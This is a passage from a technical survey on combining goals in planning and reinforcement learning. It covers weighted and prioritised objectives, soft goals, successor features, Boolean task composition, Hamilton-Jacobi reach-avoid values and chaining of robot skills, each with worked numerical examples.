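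A limit on the average allows runs that yield none of the second mineral. If the owner requires 0.4 tons of it in every run, the first site no longer qualifies, and the mixed site becomes the best choice.

Strict priority removes the trade-off. Suppose one policy always succeeds at an important goal but earns nothing on a minor one, while another succeeds 99% of the time and earns 1 on the minor goal. Strict priority selects the policy that always succeeds. A weighted sum does too if the important goal has more than 100 times the minor one's weight. A large enough weight exists in any one finite MDP, just as a large enough penalty for failure did in Kolobov and colleagues' problems with dead ends.

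A designer who would accept a tiny loss on the important goal for a huge gain on the minor one should set a limit instead.

### Soft goals in planning

Planners that use target sets of states can also weigh goals against each other. A hard goal must be true at the end of a plan, while a soft goal is optional and earns a specified utility if it is true. The utility of a plan is the total utility of the soft goals it achieves, minus the cost of its actions.

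Researchers had developed special planning algorithms for soft goals, but Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, prove that ordinary hard goals and action costs are enough. Their translation adds a hard goal for each soft goal, to record that the planner has dealt with it. There are two ways to achieve this new goal:

- "Collect" costs nothing but requires the soft goal to be true.
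- "Forgo" requires the soft goal to be false and costs as much as the soft goal was worth.

The planner can use these actions only after it has marked the ordinary part of the plan as finished. Suppose the delivery robot stays on the dry floor, each of its actions costs 1, and delivering the coffee and delivering the mail are soft goals worth 10 and 5, respectively.

| Plan | Action cost | Original utility | Forgo cost | Translated cost |
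|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver both | 8 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Deliver coffee only | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

In each row, the translated cost is 15 minus the original utility, so the plan with the lowest translated cost has the highest utility. To reach the goal region, a plan must now either achieve each item or incur a cost equal to that item's weight. The same method works for penalties and for utilities attached to combinations of facts, so coffee and mail could be worth more together than separately.

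The translation also worked well in practice. Keyder and Geffner used 110 problems from planning competitions to test planners that look for good plans without having to prove them optimal. LAMA, an ordinary planner that handles action costs, produced the best plan on 97 of the translated problems, while the most successful planner designed for soft goals did so on 34 of the originals. An earlier comparison by other researchers had favoured a specialised planner. Keyder and Geffner attribute this partly to the earlier translation not fixing the order in which the planner collects or forgoes soft goals. Without a fixed order, ten soft goals can produce 3.6 million versions of the same plan instead of one.

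### Reusing learned values

When the weights change often, an agent can save time by separating what its policies do from what their effects are worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as φ · w, where φ is a list of features of each step and w is a list of weights. For every policy π, the agent learns the successor features

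ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …],

the discounted amount of each feature that it can expect after taking action a in state s and then following π. The value of the policy for any weights is then Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

For the delivery robot, the features could be coffee delivered, mail delivered and steps onto the wet floor. From the start state, with γ = 0.9, the dry route has successor features of (0.531, 0.478, 0), and the two-trips policy has (0.729, 0.314, 0). Under the original weights of 10, 5 and −1, two trips is better, by 8.86 to 7.71. If mail becomes worth 10 and coffee 5, the dry route is better, by 7.44 to 6.78. The robot can calculate the new values by multiplying the same successor features by the new weights, without any new experience.

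It can also do better than either stored policy by using generalised policy improvement. In each state, it considers every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q^πᵢ(s, a).

When the robot arrives in the office by the dry route, delivering the coffee first is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Delivering the mail first and then returning to the stored policy, which delivers the coffee, is worth 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. The robot therefore delivers the mail first, which raises the value of the dry route from 7.44 to 7.71.

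Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. If the values contain errors of up to ε, the new policy falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). A second theorem bounds how far the new policy can fall short of the optimum. This bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has already learned an optimal policy.

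In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms and collected objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 tasks, successor features gave more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on four targets also got better at eight other targets for which it had no specialised policy.

The method works poorly when the best policy for the combined goal is unlike any stored policy. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) tests it on a "tricky" task with three places, which give rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). With equal weights, the third place, which rewards both goals, is best, giving 0.75 per step against 0.5 at the others. But an agent trained on each goal separately has learned only to go to the first two places, so its stored policies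 may never lead it to the third. Barreto and colleagues' second theorem does not help here, because with γ = 0.9 it allows a loss of up to 15, while an agent that stayed at the third place forever would earn only 7.5.

Another method averages the learned values themselves. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) uses soft Q-functions, which include a bonus for choosing actions randomly. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. If several actions suit one goal equally well, the policy continues to choose among all of them, and some may also suit another goal.

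Haarnoja and colleagues trained one robot-arm policy to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle. They then put the obstacle in the way of the stacking task and ran each policy ten times. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three runs. A policy made by combining the two policies' Q-functions avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten runs.

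The averaged value is never below the true optimal value for the combined reward, because it assumes that the agent can follow the best policy for each goal at once. Haarnoja and colleagues show that the size of the error depends on how much the two policies will disagree later. Hunt and colleagues turn this bound into an exact correction, C, so that the optimal value with equal weights is

Q(s, a) = ½Q₁(s, a) + ½Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a).

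The correction satisfies its own recurrence:

C(s, a) = −αγ E[log Σ √(π₁(a′ | s′) π₂(a′ | s′)) e^(−C(s′, a′)/α)],

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Suppose there are two such actions and no further disagreement after that. If both policies choose between them in the same way, C is 0. If one policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.6. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, C is then 0.46.

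Hunt and colleagues compared the methods on a small grid.

| Goals to combine | Generalised policy improvement | Averaged values | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Good | Fails to commit to a side | Good |
| Left and up | Often misses the chance to do both | Good | Good |
| The tricky task | Poor | Poor | Good |

The corrected average also did well with a simulated arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged robot, although generalised policy improvement did about as well with the robot. But the agent must learn an additional function for each pair of policies, and the correction becomes much harder to estimate for combinations of more than two policies. Hunt and colleagues found that an approximation that needs less computation was nearly as good on most of their tasks.

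In one class of problems, learned solutions combine exactly, without any correction. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov (2009) considers a system that drifts according to known probabilities if left alone. The controller can choose other probabilities, at a cost equal to their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the drift probabilities. If v(x) is the lowest expected cost from state x, the desirability z(x) = e^(−v(x)) satisfies a linear equation, so sums of solutions are also solutions.

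The component problems must have the same drift, running costs and final states, and differ only in the cost of ending in each final state. If the combined problem's desirability equals w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ in the final states, it does so in every other state too. The best controller mixes the component controllers, and controller k's share in state x is wₖzₖ(x) / (w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x)).

Suppose a robot drifts out of a building by the left exit with probability 0.8 and by the right exit with probability 0.2. For the goal "left", leaving by the right exit carries a penalty of 3, and the best controller raises the probability of the left exit to 0.99. For the goal "right", the penalty applies to the left exit instead, and the best controller lowers that probability to 0.17. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, Todorov's formula gives the two controllers shares of 0.77 and 0.23, which returns the probability of the left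 exit to 0.80. This is correct because both exits are now equally good, so steering would waste effort.

The combined goal here is to leave by either exit. Haarnoja and colleagues argue that robots more often need to satisfy two goals together, such as reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle, so they average values instead.

Later work has extended successor features to networks that take the goal as an input, so the agent no longer needs a fixed list of tasks. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) treat Todorov's method, successor features and soft averaging as forerunners of methods that combine goals with logical operations. Those methods learn a separate value for each possible final state and use minimums and maximums instead of weights.

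## Combining goals with and, or and not

Goal regions can be combined without weights. If A contains the states in which Sam has coffee and B contains the states in which Sam has the mail, then "coffee and mail" is the intersection of A and B, "coffee or mail" is their union, and "no coffee" is the complement of A. These set operations take a planner almost no computation. An agent that has already learned to reach A and to reach B would need much less training for the combined goals if its two solutions could be combined as easily.

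Plans for reaching two target sets, A and B, can often be combined into a plan for reaching their union. If each action has only one possible outcome, the agent can reach the union from exactly the states from which it can reach A or B, and it should go to whichever is closer. Intersections are harder, because the best routes to A and to B may both lead away from the states that the two sets share.

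### Four rooms off a corridor

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. A kitchen is two steps to its left and a storeroom is four. A library is two steps to its right and a lab is six. The kitchen and the lab have windows, and the library and the lab have printers. Each step earns −0.1. The robot ends the run by stopping in a room, which earns 2 if the room is acceptable and −0.1 if it isn't.

If the task is to stop in a room with a window, moving left is worth 1.8. Moving right is worth 1.6, because after one step to the right the best plan is to turn back to the kitchen. If the task is to stop in a room with a printer, the two values are swapped. If the robot needs a room with both, only the lab qualifies, and going there is worth 1.4. But the smaller of the two learned values is 1.6 in either direction, so it does not favor going right. Each set of values describes only the way to the nearest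 room that satisfies its own task, so neither contains information about the lab.

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with an extended value function, Q(s, g, a). It gives the value of taking action a in state s if the agent has to finish at goal g. During training, finishing at any other goal carries a very large penalty, so the agent learns a route to g even if the current task doesn't reward g. Three rules then combine tasks A and B, separately for every state, goal and action:

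- A and B: min{Q_A, Q_B}
- A or B: max{Q_A, Q_B}
- not A: Q_all + Q_none − Q_A

Q_all is the value function for the task that accepts every goal, and Q_none is the value function for the task that accepts none. The table shows the value of each room from the robot's starting point if it takes the best first step towards that room.

| Room | Window | Printer | Window and printer | Window or printer | Not window |
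|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Kitchen | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Library | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Lab | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 |

To choose an action, the robot finds the highest value over all rooms and actions. For "window and printer", the highest value is the lab's 1.4, so the robot goes right.

The rules are exact because each value is the rewards along the route plus the reward for stopping. The best route to the lab is the same for every task, so taking a minimum or maximum changes only the reward for stopping. This argument assumes that all tasks have the same states, actions and transitions, that actions are deterministic, that rewards differ between tasks only at the goals, and that there is no discounting. The rules still work if stopping can earn more than two different rewards, but then the tasks no longer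 obey all the laws of Boolean algebra. For example, "A or not A" might not give every goal the top reward.

An agent can build many tasks from a few. The yes-or-no labels "window" and "printer" together distinguish all four rooms, so combinations of them can describe any of the 2⁴ = 16 sets of rooms. Four such labels can distinguish 16 goals, so their combinations can describe any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents on a few base tasks in a grid of four rooms and in a video game where the agent sees only images. The agents then solved combined tasks without further training.

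Earlier methods approximated "and" by averaging, as Haarnoja and colleagues did for the robot that stacked Lego blocks. Averaging the rewards would give the kitchen and the library 0.95 each, although neither has both features. If the lab were 13 steps away rather than six, the robot would go to the kitchen or the library instead.

"And", "or" and "not" have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech. "Not window" requires the robot to stop in a room without a window, but the robot may still walk through the kitchen on the way to the storeroom. No room satisfies a contradictory task such as "window and not window", but the rules still produce a policy. The highest value is then −0.3, so the robot stops in the kitchen or the library.

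### Two value functions instead of six

Each room in the table has only two possible values. The kitchen is worth 1.8 in every task that accepts it and −0.3 in every task that doesn't. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this holds whenever outcomes are certain and there are two stopping rewards. A task can then be described by the set of goals it accepts. The agent can apply "and", "or" and "not" to these sets, then copy the values of accepted goals from Q_all and those of the other goals from Q_none.

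The original method learns these two functions plus one for each base task, or 2 + ⌈log₂|G|⌉ functions for |G| goals. For 16 goals, that is six. The new method always needs two. With exact values, one would be enough, because the two values of any reachable room differ by the same amount, 2.1 in the example. The agent only needs the amount of reward it would lose on the way to each goal. Logic determines which goals are acceptable, and the agent goes to the one where it would lose the least.

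Learned values are not exact, so Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested whether the additional functions help in practice. In their Rooms environment, a robot moves through a grid of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 rooms with 4, 8 or 16 goals (the middle room of the 3 × 3 grid has none). They trained each value function for the same amount of time, so the original method had more training in total. The two-function method still earned higher returns when there was little training, though both methods found the best policies with enough. The early difference probably arose because taking minimums and maximums of half-learned functions mixes values from both, whereas copying keeps all the values for one goal together. Copying was also faster, and its speed advantage grew with the number of goals.

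Boxman is a harder test in which a neural network learns from images to collect objects of certain colours and shapes. The five test tasks were "blue", "square", "blue and square", "blue or square" and "blue or square but not both". The original method needed fewer training steps per value function, but it used four functions instead of two. The two-function method came close to the best return with less total training. Both methods eventually performed about equally well.

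### Why chance breaks the rules

Suppose a robot has a single move to make. Action a reaches goal g₁ with probability 0.6, and action b reaches goal g₂ with probability 0.6. Otherwise, each reaches neither goal. Action c always reaches exactly one of the two goals, each with probability 0.5. The best action is a for g₁, b for g₂, and c if either goal will do. But the rule for "or" takes the larger of the two single-goal values, which gives 0.5 for c and 0.6 for a and b, so the robot never chooses c.

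| Action | Value for g₁ | Value for g₂ | Larger value | Sum | True value for either goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Adding the two values gives the right answer for a, b and c, because a run can't end at both goals and so the probability of ending at either is the sum of the two probabilities. But adding fails for action d, which takes the robot to a junction with two doors. The left door leads to g₁ with probability 0.9, and the right door leads to g₂ with the same probability. The value for g₁ is calculated as if the robot will choose the left door, and the value for g₂ as if it will choose the right. The robot can't go through both doors, so d is worth 0.9, but the sum of 1.8 would make it look better than c.

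The sum is correct for any one policy, just as a weighted sum of values is. It goes wrong when the two values come from policies that make different choices later. The true value is always at least the larger of the two and at most their sum. Action c is at the top of that range and d is at the bottom. If each of d's doors worked with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, d would have the same two single-goal values as c, but its true value would be 0.5 instead of 1, so no formula that uses only those two values could be right for both actions.

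Learning more value functions helps only up to a point. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct an example with one action for every non-empty set of goals. Each action sends the agent to a random member of its set, and an action for a set of k goals carries a penalty of 0.5/k². Reaching an acceptable goal earns a reward of 1. If only g₁ is acceptable, the action for {g₁} always succeeds and has an expected return of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the action for {g₁, g₂} succeeds half the time and has an expected return of 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. If both goals are acceptable, the action for {g₁, g₂} is better, with a return of 0.875. Every set of goals has its own best action, so 16 goals give 65,535 best actions, and no small collection of stored policies covers them all.

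This is a worst case that needs as many actions as there are sets of goals, whereas the robot in Rooms has five. There are also exceptions, such as the class of problems for which Todorov showed that solutions combine exactly.

To test how much chance matters in practice, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made the robot in Rooms sometimes slip and move in a random wrong direction, though stopping always worked. They varied the slip probability from 0 to 0.5 and retrained the value functions for each setting. At low probabilities, both methods stayed close to the best possible return. At high probabilities, both fell below it, the original method by more. With 16 goals, the gap between the methods depended strongly on how often "not" appeared in the task. The table shows how much higher the two-function method's average return was.

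| Share of terms with "not" | Slip 0.1 | Slip 0.3 | Slip 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 20–40% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 40–60% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 60–80% | 0.04 | 0.23 | 1.34 |
| 80–100% | 0.04 | 0.30 | 2.34 |

The top and bottom rows are based on very few tasks, but the trend is plausible because the rule for "not" combines three learned functions and their errors, whereas a minimum or maximum picks an existing value. In Boxman, where only one of the five tasks uses "not", the two methods did about equally well at every slip probability, and both fell short of the best possible return.

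### In both regions at once, or in one after the other

In the Boolean Task Algebra, a run can end at only one goal, so "and" means a single state that belongs to both regions. This is what Sam wants for coffee and mail, because Sam will still have the coffee when the robot brings the mail.

A robot that has to inspect the lab and the mail room can't be in both places at once, so the intersection of the two target sets is empty, but it can visit one and then the other. To write this task as a set of states, a designer has to add a record of which rooms the robot has visited to the state. Skill Machines, an extension of the Boolean Task Algebra, chain combined skills for tasks of this kind.

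Avoidance goals are simpler to combine, because staying out of A and staying out of B is the same as staying out of their union. The difficult combinations are visiting two regions, and visiting one region while staying out of another forever.

### Values with a meaningful sign

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for systems where failure is dangerous, handles such combinations with a different kind of value. A function r is positive inside the target and negative outside it, and usually measures the distance to the target's edge. A second function q is positive in safe states and negative in the hazard. Taking the minimum of two such functions gives the intersection of their regions, taking the maximum gives the union, and changing a function's sign gives the complement of its region.

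The score of a run is its best moment or its worst moment instead of a total. For a target, the score is the highest r that the run ever reaches. For a hazard, it is the lowest q. For a reach-avoid goal, the agent picks the best moment to count as its arrival, and the score is the smaller of r at that moment and the lowest q up to then. The value V(s) is the highest score that any policy can achieve from state s. If it is positive, the agent can succeed from s. If it is negative, it can't. (Some authors reverse the signs, as the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does.)

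When actions have certain outcomes, the reach-avoid value satisfies

V(s) = min{q(s), max{r(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}},

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a. The inner maximum says that the agent can count the current state as its arrival or carry on, and the minimum lowers the value if the current state is unsafe.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of positions from 0 to 5, with a hazard at 2 and a target at 4. Let r be 0.5 minus the robot's distance to the target, and let q be its distance to the hazard minus 0.5.

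| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 (hazard) | 3 | 4 (target) | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| q | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| V | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The values are positive at positions 3, 4 and 5, which are exactly the positions from which the robot can arrive safely. From 0 or 1 it would have to cross the hazard.

As with reach probabilities, the equation has false solutions. Setting V to 0.5 at both 0 and 1 also satisfies it, because each position can take its value from the other. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removes them with a discounted version:

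V(s) = (1 − γ) min{r(s), q(s)} + γ min{q(s), max{r(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}}.

This equation has only one solution, which approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. For smaller γ, the sign can be wrong when the target is far away. If r is 0.5 in the target and −1 everywhere else, and there is no hazard nearby, a state d steps from the target has a discounted value of −1 + 1.5γᵈ. With γ = 0.99, this value is negative whenever the target is more than 40 steps away, even though the agent can reach it.

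The same 2021 paper also describes training agents to minimize an ordinary discounted sum of costs. According to the paper, this approach has problems because the sum is only a proxy for reaching the target safely, so the results depend on the environment's layout.

Another advantage over weighted sums is that the units of r and q don't affect which states have a positive value. Multiplying r by 10 changes the size of some values but never their sign, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many metres of progress are worth one metre of clearance. But an agent that maximizes the size of the value may, for example, reach the target and then move far away to increase its safety margin.

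### Why the smaller value can be too optimistic

If outcomes are certain, "or" is as simple for these values as it is for regions, because the value of reaching A or B is the larger of the two separate values. For "and", taking the smaller value gives the correct score for any single run, but it can be wrong for the best achievable score.

The true value for "and" is never higher than the smaller of the two goals' separate values, and it is lower when the best policies for the two goals conflict. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small boat that has to deliver supplies to two islands in a wide river, one to the west and one to the east, at the same distance downstream. The boat starts far enough upstream to reach either island, but the current is too strong for it to cross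 from one to the other. The value for each island is positive, so the minimum of the two is also positive, even though the boat can't visit both. The same conflict can arise when one goal is to avoid something, as when a person with a bat can hit a piñata or avoid hitting the friend holding it, but can't do both.

Sharpless and colleagues (2025) found exact replacements for two cases by counting arrival at one target only if the rest of the task is still possible from there.

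For two targets, let V₁ and V₂ be the values of reaching each one separately. The new target function is

r̃ = max{min{r₁, V₂}, min{r₂, V₁}}.

The function r̃ is positive in states where the agent is at one target and can still reach the other. The value of reaching such a state equals the value of visiting both targets. At the western island, r₁ is positive but V₂ is negative, so r̃ is negative. r̃ is also negative at the eastern island, so the boat's combined value is correctly negative.

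The other case is reaching a target while avoiding a hazard forever, including after arrival. The new target function is r̃ = min{r, V_A}, where V_A is the value of avoiding the hazard forever. The agent then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with r̃ and q. This matters in one test task, where a simulated fighter jet has to fly through a zone with a wall behind it. The ordinary reach-avoid objective doesn't cover what happens after the jet reaches the zone, so the resulting policy may enter at an angle that makes a crash inevitable.

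Both theorems require actions to have deterministic outcomes. The values depend only on the ordinary state, but the policy also needs memory. For example, a robot midway between two targets has to remember which one it has already visited so that it can head for the other. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state, which are the best r₁ and best r₂ so far, or the best r and worst q for the hazard task. They prove that no further memory can improve the result. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) covers the related question of when an agent should switch from the combined value to the value of the remaining task.

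A learning algorithm based on these formulas ranked first or second against ten other methods on every task, in simulations of a hopping robot, a fighter jet, a rolling robot and a running cheetah. Most of the other methods often achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both.

### More than two targets

*Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) extends the same construction to any number of targets.

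If the agent must reach the targets in a fixed order, it works backwards, starting with the value of reaching the last target. It then counts reaching the second-to-last target only in states where this value is positive, and repeats this step back to the first target, so N targets need N values. In tests, the resulting algorithm reliably guided a simulated point around buildings to up to 128 targets in order.

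If the agent can reach the targets in any order, it needs a value for every set of targets that might remain. With three targets A, B and C, it needs seven values: one for each target alone, one for each pair and one for all three. Reaching A counts if the value for B and C together is positive at A. N targets need 2ᴺ − 1 values, so ten targets need 1,023. This growth resembles that of the travelling salesman problem and also occurs in methods that track progress with automata. The algorithm did worse as the number of unordered targets rose, but it still outperformed the methods it was compared with.

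Some tasks require an agent to keep returning to several places forever. Each value in such a task depends on the next, and the last depends on the first, so there is no end to work backwards from. Sharpless and colleagues solve these circular problems with another discounted equation that also has a single solution. They tested this method on two real drones that had to keep visiting delivery points and meeting a four-legged robot for new supplies.

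### Opponents and chance

Even the rule for "or" can fail when an opponent, or a disturbance treated as one, can interfere. If an opponent decides whether the agent ends up in A or in B, the agent is certain to reach one of them but can't guarantee either. The value of each set is then negative, while the value of their union is positive.

*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) shows that the formulas for two targets and for a target with a permanent hazard still hold. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, extend this to longer lists of targets with a fixed time limit. Their result covers targets in any order if the same safety rules apply throughout. If the order is fixed, the rules may change after each arrival, but only by becoming looser. More generally,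 obeying the current rules for longer before starting the rest of the task must never make the whole task easier.

In their counterexample, an object moves along a line at a speed of up to 1 in either direction, and the opponent fully controls its movement. It starts at position 0 at time 0. The first target consists of positions below 1.5 between times 1 and 2, and positions below 2.75 between times 3 and 4. Once the object has reached the first target, a new rule forbids positions up to 1.5 between times 2 and 3. The second target includes every position on the line between times 4 and 5.

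The task succeeds whatever the opponent does. The object always passes through the first opening. If it then stays above 1.5 between times 2 and 3, that arrival counts. If it doesn't, it can't get past 2.75 before the second opening, so the later arrival counts instead, because the forbidden period is over by then. However, the formula counts an arrival only if the rest of the task is guaranteed at that moment. The rest isn't guaranteed at the first opening, because the opponent can still push the object into the forbidden positions. The second arrival isn't guaranteed either, because the object misses the second opening if the opponent pushes it steadily upwards. The formula therefore gives the task a negative value, even though the task always succeeds.

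When outcomes are random, Sharpless, So and colleagues' equalities become inequalities, because the average of a maximum is generally not the maximum of the averages. A positive average score also no longer guarantees success. For example, a policy that succeeds by a margin of 3 half the time and fails by a margin of 1 the other half has an average score of 1. The equalities can still be useful as approximations. When Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues added random disturbances to the simulated cheetah, their algorithm still outperformed the other methods on the two-target task. On the task with a permanent hazard, every method did badly at the highest noise level.

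Probabilities are a sounder measure here. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows that the probability of reaching a target before a hazard, within a time limit, equals an ordinary expected sum of rewards, so standard learning algorithms can maximize it. Working backwards also gives the exact probability of visiting several targets. When the agent reaches one target, its reward is the highest probability of visiting the rest from there. Suppose the river's current varies. The boat can always reach either island first, but it can then cross from west to east only with probability 0.3, or from east to west with probability 0.5. It should go to the eastern island first, which gives it a 0.5 chance of supplying both. Taking the smaller of the two separate reach probabilities would give 1.

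## Goals in sequence and over time

Many tasks have an order, such as fetching a key before opening a door. To plan for "reach A, then B", an agent has to know where in A it will arrive, because B may be easy to reach from one part of A and impossible from another.

Suppose a robot must enter a basement and then get to the boiler. A wall divides the basement into east and west halves, and the boiler is in the east half. Once the robot is in the basement, it can't leave. A lift gets the robot down with probability 0.9 but is equally likely to open on either side of the wall. A steep ramp leads only to the east half, and the robot gets down it with probability 0.7. From the east half, the robot is certain to reach the boiler.

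| Way down | Arrives in the east | Arrives in the west | Reaches the basement | Reaches the boiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Ramp | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The lift is better for reaching the basement, but the ramp is better for the whole task. The general formula is

P(A, then B) = Σ P(the robot enters A at x) κ_B(x),

where the sum runs over the states x in A, and κ_B(x) is the highest probability of reaching B from x. No shortcut that uses only the total probability of reaching A will do. Multiplying it by the average of κ_B over the two halves, which is 0.5, gives 0.45 for the lift and 0.35 for the ramp, so the lift wrongly comes out ahead.

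A planner can avoid the mistake by working backwards from the boiler, as with the boat that had to supply two islands. This finds the best plan for the boiler, but the resulting skill suits only that task. If the next job is in the west half, the robot has to plan its way down again.

### Controllers chained end to start

Roboticists have an older solution that lets them reuse skills. *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999) chains controllers so that the states where each one ends all lie within the set from which the next is sure to work. The paper borrows Matthew Mason's image of a funnel, which guides sand to its spout from anywhere within its rim. If one funnel's spout is above another's mouth, the sand passes through both.

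To build a chain, the designer starts with the controller that achieves the final goal and assigns it every state from which it works. The designer then looks for a controller that ends inside this set, assigns it the unassigned states it can handle, and repeats the process. The result is a map that assigns one controller to each region of the state space. This procedure is the repeated strong preimage from "Goals as sets of states to reach", with whole controllers in place of single actions.

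Burridge and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had to catch a thrown ping-pong ball on a flat paddle and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. A thin beam divided the workspace. The arm could pass under the beam but couldn't carry the ball across, so it had to bat the ball over. No single controller could do all this, so the chain combined several versions of a juggling controller, each aimed at a different spot, with a controller for catching and another for letting the ball settle on the paddle.

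The robot chooses a controller based on the ball's current position instead of following a stored plan. If something knocks the ball off course, the controller assigned to the new position takes over, and if the ball lands closer to the goal, the robot skips the controllers in between. The guarantee depends on how well the designers know the set of states where each controller works. Burridge and colleagues had no exact formula for these sets, so they used cautious estimates from experiments and simulation. Noise still occasionally pushed the ball outside the estimated sets, but they report that the robot coped with a wide range of throws.

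*Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) notes that a chain of two funnels is also a funnel, so a planner can keep extending it. But the test for joining two funnels is all or nothing. The lift fails because some of its arrivals are on the wrong side of the wall, and the ramp fails because the robot isn't certain to get down it. A designer who insists on guarantees would therefore have no plan for the boiler, although the ramp works 70% of the time.

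### A record of where and when a skill ends

Ringstrom and Schrater replace the all-or-nothing test with probabilities. From the goal and constraint functions in their equation for κ, they calculate a kernel for each skill,

η(x′, t | x),

which is the probability that the skill, if it starts in state x, ends in state x′ after t steps. The kernel has separate parts for success and failure. A skill fails if it breaks a constraint or enters a state from which it can no longer succeed. Adding up the success part over all end states and times gives κ(x), and adding up the failure part gives 1 − κ(x).

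The kernel for doing skill 1 and then skill 2 is

η₁₂(y, T | x) = Σ η₂(y, T − t | x′) η₁(x′, t | x),

where the sum runs over every state x′ and time t at which skill 1 may end. If the robot uses only the success parts, the formula gives the probability that both skills succeed. Like a chain of funnels, the result has the same form as its parts, so the robot can add a third skill in the same way.

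Suppose the ramp takes four steps with probability 0.4 and six steps with probability 0.3, and otherwise the robot gets stuck. Getting from the foot of the ramp to the boiler takes three or five steps, with equal probability. The robot then reaches the boiler after seven steps with probability 0.20, after nine with probability 0.35 and after eleven with probability 0.15. The total probability of success is 0.70, but it falls to 0.55 if the battery lasts only nine steps.

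A kernel shows that the lift is a poor way to reach the boiler, but it doesn't supply a better way down. Ringstrom and Schrater therefore give the agent a separate skill for each end state that matters, so two lakes on a map count as two goals. They prove that if the outcome of every action is certain, and the agent has a skill for every combination of final state and final action, then some sequence of skills is an optimal plan.

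### Keeping thirst off the map

The recorded times also make larger problems manageable. In Ringstrom and Schrater's main example, a honey badger must bring honey and flowers to a friend across a mountain range. It needs a key for the door in the mountain pass, and it will die if it doesn't drink. A full state includes its position, its hydration and three yes-or-no facts about what it has collected. With 100 positions and 12 levels of hydration, there are 100 × 12 × 8 = 9,600 states, and each further need or fact would multiply that number.

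Ringstrom and Schrater calculate each walking skill on the map alone. Hydration falls at a known rate during a walk, so the agent only needs to know how long the walk takes to predict how thirsty it will be at the end. In symbols,

η(z′, x′, t | z, x) = η(x′, t | x) ρ(z′ | z, t),

where z stands for everything other than position, and ρ predicts how z changes in t steps if the agent doesn't interfere with it.

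This factoring works only if everything outside the map follows a single default rule while a skill runs, whatever route the agent takes. The skill must therefore avoid any step that would trigger another change, such as drinking from a lake, unless that change is its goal. The goal must also not depend on z, and the constraints must split into a separate test for each variable. If the badger might die of thirst on the way, an extra term must account for walks that end early.

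A map with hot and cold regions breaks the single-rule condition, because the agent's temperature depends on its route. Ringstrom and Schrater handle this case by limiting each skill to one region and chaining the skills. Their agent would overheat if it went straight to its goal, so it detours through the cold region.

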